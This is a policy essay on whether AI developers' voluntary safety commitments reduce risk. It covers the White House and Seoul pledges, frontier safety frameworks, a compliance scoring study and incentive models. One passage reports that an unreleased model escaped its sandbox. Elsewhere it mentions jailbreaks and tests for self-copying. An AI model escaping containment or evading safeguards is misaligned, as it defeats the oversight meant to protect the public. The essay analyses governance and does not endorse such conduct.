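# Safety commitments that AI developers can keep without reducing the risk

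## What AI developers have promised since 2023

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will do or refrain from something for the sake of safety. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made many of them, some alone, as policies on their own websites, and others jointly, at a government's invitation. Typical commitments are to test a model before release, guard it against theft, and withhold it if it proves too dangerous. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although a few governments have begun to write parts of them into law.

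A developer can fully keep some safety commitments without making the harm that prompted them any less likely. When a company offers a commitment, regulators therefore have to judge whether it will lower the risk or whether they need a rule as well.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ChatGPT had come out the year before, and the United States had no law written for models of its kind. The companies agreed to eight commitments, which the White House summarised in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In plain words, each company promised to:

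1. Test its models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses before release, using its own staff and outside experts. Developers call this red-teaming, because the testers play the part of an attacker. The tests were to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias.
2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous abilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
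3. Protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for example with bounties.
5. Develop watermarks or similar labels by which people can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish a report on each major new model, with its abilities, its limits, the uses it suits and the results of safety tests.
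7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, has two clauses that the summary lacks. Under the clause on scope, a promise that mentions particular models applies only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. The clause on duration states that the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

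Four of the seven companies acted on the second promise within days. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). They made the same eight promises, but with a different rule for which models they covered. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for this second group, covers models more powerful than the best one the company itself has produced. A company well behind OpenAI could therefore still have models in scope. Apple became the sixteenth signer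 on 26 July 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Ee and O'Brien, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, noted that the companies' 2023 commitments did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework soon afterwards.

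Governments then asked the rest of the industry to follow. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included all seven original White House signers, and Cohere and IBM from the second group. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

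Each signer promised to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company was to state the point at which a risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, how it would check whether a model had reached that point, and what it would do then. The signers went further than the White House group in one way, by promising that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also reaffirmed all eight of the 2023 promises in nearly the same words.

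The rest of the text deals with how a company runs its framework. Signers were to assign roles and resources inside the company and report publicly on how they carried out the commitments. They could withhold details if publishing them would raise the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. If their approaches changed as the science developed, they were to publish the changes and the reasons.

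### How a frontier safety framework works

Most frameworks center on what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. In an if-then commitment, the developer states in advance what specific step it will take if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks in detail, and most of them follow a broadly similar procedure.

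A developer first decides which dangers to look for through threat modelling, which means working out how something a model can do could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. The dangers developers list most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI tracks these three, and counts chemical weapons with biological ones. Google DeepMind's list is longer and includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Cohere's list is of a different sort and includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

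The developer then sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks have them. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human help once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. Other developers prefer numerical thresholds. xAI, for instance, ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

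The developer then tests the model. For biological weapons, the developer may compare the model's answers to expert-written questions with those of specialists. It may also run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Because a careless test can make a model look weaker than it is, seven of the frameworks include a promise to draw out its full abilities. Nine cover when tests take place, usually before release and often also during training and after release.

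If a model reaches or comes close to a threshold, the developer adds two kinds of safeguards. Security measures keep outsiders and unauthorised staff away from the weights. Deployment safeguards make it harder for users to misuse the model. For example, the developer may filter requests and answers, monitor accounts, or give access only to users whose identity it has checked. All twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, and eleven include security measures.

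Last, the developer judges the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model. It may have red-teamers attack the new safeguards, or write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to use in a given setting. Under its framework, OpenAI cannot release a "High" model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. Meta's rule is not to release a model at its "high" level, and to stop developing one at its "critical" level if it cannot reduce the risk. At Nvidia, models with higher risk scores need approval from more senior people, up to an independent committee. Nine of the frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

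Developers have already had to use these procedures. OpenAI judged that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. These developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

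By METR's count, twelve developers, all Seoul signers, had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Of the other eight signers, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without a framework (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The frameworks change often. Anthropic issued at least four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 in METR's *Published company policies*.

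Some laws now require such frameworks. They include California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and the newer state laws that CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares in *Toward a Federal Framework*. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary accord at the White House, on internal controls and audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026: *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

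### Why governments accept promises in place of rules

Voluntary commitments are used largely because they are faster than regulation. The first seven companies took on their commitments immediately in July 2023, while the Biden administration was still drafting an executive order, which it issued that October. In September the White House described the promises as a "bridge to government action". Legislation is slower still. Bengio and colleagues point out that a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, whereas the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. The European Union was already working on its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and had to revise the text to cover models that generate language and images.

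A rule can also go out of date once it is in force. Several governments decided which models to regulate based on how much computing power their training used. Developers have since found that they can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers, which this measure does not count.

Governments also know less than the companies do. A developer knows what data it trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and it often has more capable models in-house than any it sells. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues add that some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research at all. Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto professor whom the UK government quoted in *Historic first as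 companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, said the public and governments "lack visibility to be able to assess and mitigate the risks". Officials who write detailed rules without that visibility may well write bad ones, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. A promise to test and report at least gives officials some information while they decide.

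In the United States, politics has narrowed the choice further. Congress has passed no law on frontier models. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have placed duties on developers, firms that rent out computing power, and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The state's later law, SB 53, is much less demanding. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation and in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

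The White House's resistance to oversight weakened in April 2026, when Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Officials began to consider having the government review the most capable models before release. According to CSIS, the order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their models.

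Promises can also cover companies in many countries at once. The Seoul signers are headquartered in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and no single legislature has authority over all of them. A treaty might bind them all, but governments with different priorities would first have to agree on its terms. The Seoul text was ready to sign six months after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

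Few of those involved in 2023 and 2024 described the promises as a permanent substitute for law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. To some extent they have. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry was already doing. The signers of the September 2026 accord also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

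## Keeping a promise and reducing a risk

A company can keep a promise without reducing the risk. Promises can also fail in other ways, so it helps to have a separate word for each kind of failure.

### Cosmetic and substantive commitments

A commitment's target risk is the harm that the developer says it is meant to address. For instance, when companies promised to guard their models' weights, the target risk was that someone would steal a dangerous model and use it.

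A commitment is substantive if keeping it makes the target risk noticeably smaller than it would otherwise have been, and cosmetic if a developer can keep it in full while leaving that risk about where it was.

A developer can usually keep a promise in more than one way, and the definitions here assume it chooses the least demanding. R₀ is the target risk if the developer makes no promise, and R₁ is the risk if it does the minimum that the promise's wording requires. The commitment is substantive if R₁ is noticeably lower than R₀, and cosmetic if the two are about equal. A developer that does more than the minimum may reduce the risk a good deal, but a regulator can't count on the extra work because the developer could stop it at any time without breaking its promise.

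The 2023 promise to reward outsiders who find flaws is an example. Jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a language model to ignore its safeguards, are an important kind of flaw. A year after the promise, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded them. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rates AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter that even a programme that leaves out many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment". Such a programme may still find ordinary software bugs, but it does little to stop people misusing the model.

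Nobody can measure these risks precisely, and "noticeably" has no natural cut-off. In practice, a regulator could count a reduction as noticeable if it is large enough to affect the decision on whether to make a rule. Whether a commitment meets that test also depends on which harm the regulator has in mind. Securing a model's weights makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from asking the model for help with a cyberattack.

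Neither definition depends on motive. A sincere company may promise a procedure that turns out not to work, and a company that only wants good publicity may promise something that works well. Officials can rarely find out a company's motive, but they have a better chance of finding out whether its promise reduces the risk. They can also call a promise cosmetic without accusing anyone of bad faith.

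### Broken promises, vague promises, lies and first steps

Critics of a company's safety promises often make a different complaint, that the company did not keep them. According to Transformer, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although they had promised the White House they would. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying. If that testing is not enough, Meta broke its promise, and a regulator could insist that it run the missing tests. A regulator gains nothing by insisting that a company keep a cosmetic promise, because the company has already done what it said it would do.

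A promise is vague when its wording does not specify what counts as keeping it. In 2023, for example, the companies committed "generally" to goals such as "protecting children". Vague promises are often cosmetic, because a developer can meet the least demanding interpretation by doing very little, but a precise promise can be cosmetic too. Suppose a developer promises to ask each new model 500 questions about biological weapons, and does so every time. If it would release the model regardless of the answers, the tests do not change the risk.

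Whether a developer is lying depends on what it knows or intends. It might claim to have run tests that it never ran, or promise tests that it has no plan to run. That promise could still be substantive, because keeping it would reduce the risk. A cosmetic commitment, however, can be free of false statements.

Honest first steps are harder to tell apart from cosmetic commitments. Several people told Transformer that the White House promises were a good first step, partly because they let policymakers see possible rules in action. A promise to test models and publish the results may prevent no harm this year but still help reduce the risk if lawmakers use those results to write a good law two years later. Anyone who defends a commitment on these grounds should be able to say what the next step is and when it is due. Chris Painter of METR thought voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely: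 "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

### Activities and outcomes

Commitments also differ in whether they cover an activity or an outcome. An activity commitment is a promise to carry out a procedure, such as testing a model or hiring an auditor. An outcome commitment is a promise of a stated result, such as a level of risk or security. A company promises an activity if it says "outside experts will try to get weapons advice from our model before we release it", and an outcome if it says "no novice will be able to get weapons advice from the model we release".

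Most of the eight White House promises are activity commitments, such as those to test models and publish reports. The Seoul signers came closer to an outcome commitment when they promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

Activities are much easier to check than levels of risk. An auditor can find out whether a test took place, but when the harm is a rare disaster, it is hard to observe whether the risk is low. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and a safeguard halves it. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it, so an observer who saw none would learn almost nothing about whether the safeguard worked.

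An activity commitment can still be substantive if people understand well how the activity lowers the risk. One plausible example is a rule that no employee acting alone can copy a model's weights, since it directly blocks one way of stealing them. An outcome commitment can also be cosmetic, for instance if the promised result would have happened anyway.

Sociologists who study organisations use the term "decoupling" for the gap between what an organisation says and what it achieves. They usually describe it as a gap between policy and practice, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reviewed the research and argued that this account obscures a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy has little bearing on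 its intended purpose.

The two gaps correspond closely to broken promises and cosmetic commitments. A company has a gap between policy and practice if it promises to test its models and doesn't. If it runs every test but the results never affect what it releases, the gap is between means and ends. OpenAI may have come close to this second gap with GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. Transformer, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that OpenAI had rushed the internal testing in one week. A whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI had tested the model before release, as it promised in 2023, but a test protects the public only if a bad result can delay the launch.

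Bromley and Powell link the change to growing pressure on organisations to be transparent and to match their practices to their policies. This suggests that if regulators press companies only to prove they have kept their promises, companies have a reason to promise things they can easily prove they have done, whether or not those things make anyone safer.

Bromley and Powell also describe what happens when organisations monitor activities whose connection to the goal is unclear. Their internal structures grow more complex, they are always reforming themselves, and resources often drift away from their core goals. The loss of resources matters for AI companies because people who know how to make models safer are scarce. A safety researcher who spends a month documenting a test of little value can't spend that month on a better one, so a cosmetic commitment could leave the public slightly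 worse off. However, Bromley and Powell were writing about organisations in general, long before AI companies made any of these promises.

### How sixteen companies scored on their White House promises

The most thorough check on the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. It scored all sixteen signers on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024.

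The promises were worded too loosely to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators. Each indicator was a phrase from the White House text that they could turn into a yes-or-no question. For instance, the promise on research into harms to society became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. To earn the point for trust and safety, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

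Wang and colleagues then collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents, and used an AI search engine to find more. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 pairs, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest, and attributed many of the disagreements to the wording of the promises.

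The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business practices better, because all fifteen companies had had more than a year to act.

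Scores varied even more between promises than between these groups of signers. Companies did best on watermarks and other labels for AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. But eight of the sixteen made no models that produce sound or images, and received full marks by default. The other eight averaged 84%, which was still the highest score for any promise. This promise is cosmetic for a company with nothing to label, at least until it builds an image or sound model.

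The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three points each, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting disloyal staff.

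For the other five promises, the scores for particular indicators are more telling than an average.

| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Join a body for sharing information | 16 |
| Report which uses the model is not suited to | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a body that shares information on risks | 7 |
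| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every danger the White House listed | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a body because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that members shared information about risks there, so they gave no further points for membership. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models for testing. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every listed danger.

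### Whether cheap promises scored better than costly ones

If companies mainly kept the easy promises, those should have scored higher than the hard ones. Wang and colleagues did not estimate how hard each promise was to keep, so any comparison has to rely on rough judgment.

The scores mostly fit the idea. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which any company selling a product would want to do, and nearly all listed unsuitable uses. Far fewer showed that they had protected their weights, given a safety team real authority, or let the government examine their models. These steps cost money or give someone the power to obstruct the company.

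The clearest evidence comes from the promise to share information, because all four of its indicators concern the same subject. Fewer companies met the more demanding indicators. Every company had joined a body, but only seven belonged to one that shared information about risks, and only two gave the government non-public information.

Cost does not explain some of the scores. None of the companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although a modest education campaign would cost a company of this size very little. Bug bounties are also cheap for large technology firms, and Wang and colleagues were surprised that companies scored so low on them, since publicizing a bounty brings in more reports. Watermarking takes substantial engineering, but companies scored well on it, even counting only those that had something to label.

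The study cannot rule out another explanation for the pattern. Many of the promises that are easy to keep are also the most visible. A company that promises to publish a report keeps that promise in public. A company that promises to protect its weights does the work in private and has good reason to keep the details from thieves. A low score for security may therefore mean that a company did little, or that it did a lot without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy is sensible, but they point out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three security measures, so the others could probably say more than they do.

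The same difficulty affects the study as a whole. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them. Companies could also earn points without doing much, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps that met a minimum standard even when the company also worked against the goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

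The overall score also does not weight promises by the danger they address, since every indicator counts for one point. Public reporting has seven indicators and weight security has three, so a company can earn more than twice as many points for publishing as for securing its model weights. OpenAI scored 83% because it had documented 25 of 30 items. That score does not show that OpenAI had reduced any risk by 83%, or even that it was safer than a company that scored 50%.

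These scores don't compare the risk with what it would have been without the promise, so they can't show whether a promise was substantive. They do show how little outsiders could confirm more than a year after fifteen of the sixteen companies had signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set a specific goal, state what evidence would show that a company has met it, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. Those changes would make broken promises easier to catch, but a company could still satisfy all of them with a well-documented activity that does nothing for safety.

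### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In the same month as the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from expensive specialised chips that OpenAI also needs to train and run its products.

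This promise was specific, and keeping it would have been expensive. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The promise was an activity commitment, since OpenAI promised to spend resources on research and could not promise that the research would succeed.

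OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year later, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. When it asked for extra chips between budget rounds, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

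The sources spoke anonymously, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. One disagreed with the others about when the shortage began, saying it had existed from the start, not just since the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It has since said it continues to uphold the commitment.

Although OpenAI promised a specific percentage, it could interpret the promise in several ways. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant equal amounts each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so the company could count work done outside Superalignment. The 20% applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured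 by July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. On a generous reading of these terms, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

A similar figure came up in August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring needed about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That extra computing power is for running the monitoring, whereas the 2023 promise was a budget for research.

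If Kahn's sources are right, the team never got the computing power that OpenAI had led people to expect. The promise was still substantial, because a fifth of a leading company's computing power could have supported a great deal of research on a problem that OpenAI said it could not yet solve. It is uncertain, as with any research, whether that work would have noticeably lowered the risk. But the promise was specific enough for people inside the company to notice the shortfall and describe it to a reporter.

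The White House promise to advance AI safety research was much easier to keep. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for it, based on what the company disclosed by the end of 2024, the year it disbanded its Superalignment team.

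## Why a developer would choose an easy promise

A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to prefer promises that are easy to keep, even if nobody there means to mislead anyone. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A developer gains credit by making safety promises. Credit can be praise from officials, trust from customers, or less pressure for a law.
2. Outsiders can check whether a developer kept a promise more easily than they can check whether the risk fell, so the credit depends mainly on the promise.
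3. Some promises cost much more to keep than others.

If these assumptions are true, a developer with a limited budget does best by choosing the promises that earn the most credit per dollar. Suppose a yearly safety report would earn 8 units of credit for $1 million, and a security programme would earn 10 units for $20 million. The report earns 8 units per million dollars and the security programme earns half a unit, so the company promises the report, regardless of which would make people safer.

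An easy promise can still reduce risk. A rule that no employee acting alone can copy a model's weights may take little effort to adopt and yet prevent a theft. But a developer that cares only about credit has no reason to prefer that rule to an equally easy promise that does nothing.

### The credit that promises earn

A company can earn credit for a promise before it has done anything to keep it. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the latest White House accord, President Trump said he thought he was "seeing tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber and colleagues. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

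Praise matters more to a company if it changes what people demand from government. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which suggests that a joint promise, like those of 2023 and 2024, may reduce demand for regulation more than the same promise from one company. The experiments did not cover AI, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

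Critics can also reduce the credit a developer gets for an easy promise. *Greenwashing and Public Demand for Government Regulation* describes a survey experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, some of whom read accusations that companies had exaggerated their environmental efforts. The accusations lowered their belief that self-regulation works. A developer that expects researchers and journalists to examine its promises therefore has less to gain from an empty one, provided that voters and officials hear what the critics find.

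### Rewarding what outsiders can measure

The second premise is familiar to economists who study pay. They call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. Here the public is the principal, the developer is the agent, and credit takes the place of wages. The principal often can't measure what it wants, so it rewards something else.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, traces the idea to a 1975 article by Steven Kerr, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of Gibbons's examples is Sears, which paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Some mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs. California officials prepared to close the repair business statewide, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

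Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when a reward of this kind does more harm than good. They start with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure, and preferred a fixed salary.

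In one of their models, a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The contractor doesn't mind a certain amount of work and, for a flat fee, will divide those hours however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on detail costs the contractor part of the bonus, so the contractor puts all the hours into speed. The homeowner therefore does best by offering no bonus.

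This result assumes that the tasks compete for the same hours and that the agent is willing to do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Both assumptions are plausible for AI companies, whose safety staff are scarce and often care about the problem. If officials and journalists give credit only for published reports, a company may move people from security work it was already doing to writing reports.

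As a partial remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could have one team write its public reports and another protect its model weights, and not judge the second team by what it publishes. That protects the security team's time, but the developer still decides how many people to put on each team.

### A worked example

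Gibbons sets out a simple version of the model that shows how much a bad measure can cost. Suppose a developer can put effort *a* into publishing reports and effort *b* into security work, such as protecting model weights. The numbers below are invented, and all are in the same units of money.

The value of the risk reduction is V = a + 9b, where a is the amount of reporting and b is the amount of security work, so a unit of security work does nine times as much good as a unit of reporting. The public can't see V and instead rewards a score, P = 9a + b, which gives reporting nine times the weight of security work. The total cost is ½a² + ½b², so each extra unit of either kind of work costs more than the last.

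An extra unit of reporting adds 1 to V and costs about *a*, so it would be best for everyone if the developer stopped at a = 1 and, by the same reasoning, at b = 9. The risk reduction would then be worth 1 + 81 = 82 and cost 41, leaving a net benefit of 41.

Suppose the developer cares only about credit, and receives *r* for each point of P. An extra unit of reporting earns it 9*r*, and an extra unit of security earns it *r*, so it chooses a = 9*r* and b = *r*. The risk reduction is worth 9*r* + 9*r* = 18*r*, and the cost is 41*r*². The net benefit, 18*r* − 41*r*², is greatest when *r* = 18/82, or about 0.22, where it is only about 2.

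| | Reports (a) | Security (b) | Score (P) | Risk reduction (V) | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for everyone | 1 | 9 | 18 | 82 | 41 | 41 |
| Best reward on the score (r = 0.22) | 1.98 | 0.22 | 18 | 3.95 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Full reward on the score (r = 1) | 9 | 1 | 82 | 18 | 41 | −23 |

The first two rows have the same score of 18 points, so someone who saw only the score could not tell the developer that did the ideal work from one that achieved about a twentieth as much. In the third row, a stronger reward raises the score to 82, but the developer spends more on the work than the risk reduction is worth. In the model, a careful principal avoids this by keeping the reward small. Nobody sets the amount of credit that AI companies get from the press and politicians, so the real reward could easily be too large.

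The loss can also be expressed as an angle. The weights in V and P are two arrows, one pointing to (1, 9) and the other to (9, 1). The cosine of the angle θ between them measures their alignment. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here

cos θ = (1×9 + 9×1) / (√82 × √82) = 18/82 ≈ 0.22,

which is an angle of about 77 degrees. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the best reward captures cos² θ of the attainable net benefit. In this example that is 0.22², or about 5%, which matches the 1.98 out of 41 in the table.

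Both kinds of work cost the same, so the gap comes entirely from the measure. If security work cost more, the developer would do even less of it for the same reward.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by those two properties. A distorted measure rewards the wrong work, and a risky one varies by chance. The example has only distortion. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's earlier work, warns that a measure can be closely correlated with the goal and still be bad to reward. For instance, large AI companies might have both more reports and better security than small ones because they have more staff. A regulator who noticed the correlation could wrongly conclude that rewarding reports would improve security.

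The 5% also depends on the assumption that the two kinds of work don't affect each other. Writing a report may make security work easier, for example if the staff have to examine their own defences to describe them. Budde has a formula for such cases. With the cost function from his example, a² − ab + b², the best reward on P would capture about 42% of the attainable net benefit.

If reports and security compete for the same people, rewarding the score P can lead to less risk reduction than offering no reward. Suppose a company has ten safety staff who each contribute one unit of effort. Without a reward, it puts five on reports and five on security, which gives a risk reduction worth 50 and a score of 50. Rewarding the score gives the company a reason to move all ten to reports, which raises its score to 90 but cuts the risk reduction to 10.

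The public can do better by paying for a better measure, a point Gibbons and Kaplan (2015) make about companies in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*. If the score counted reports and security equally, at 5 points each, the best reward would capture 25 of the 41 in net benefit attainable in the original example, or 61%. The new measure would be worth paying up to about 23 for. For a developer's promises, the better measure might be an outside inspection of its security, which costs far more than reading its reports. Such a measure can still fail once companies start trying to score well on it.

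### Why an easy promise is a weak signal

Outsiders might also use promises to learn which developers are careful. The economist Michael Spence described how this can work in a 1973 article on the job market. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. If less able people find a degree so much harder to get that it isn't worth their while, having one is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Political scientists apply the same reasoning to states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a resolute person can stand out by sending a signal that would be too burdensome for someone who isn't resolute.

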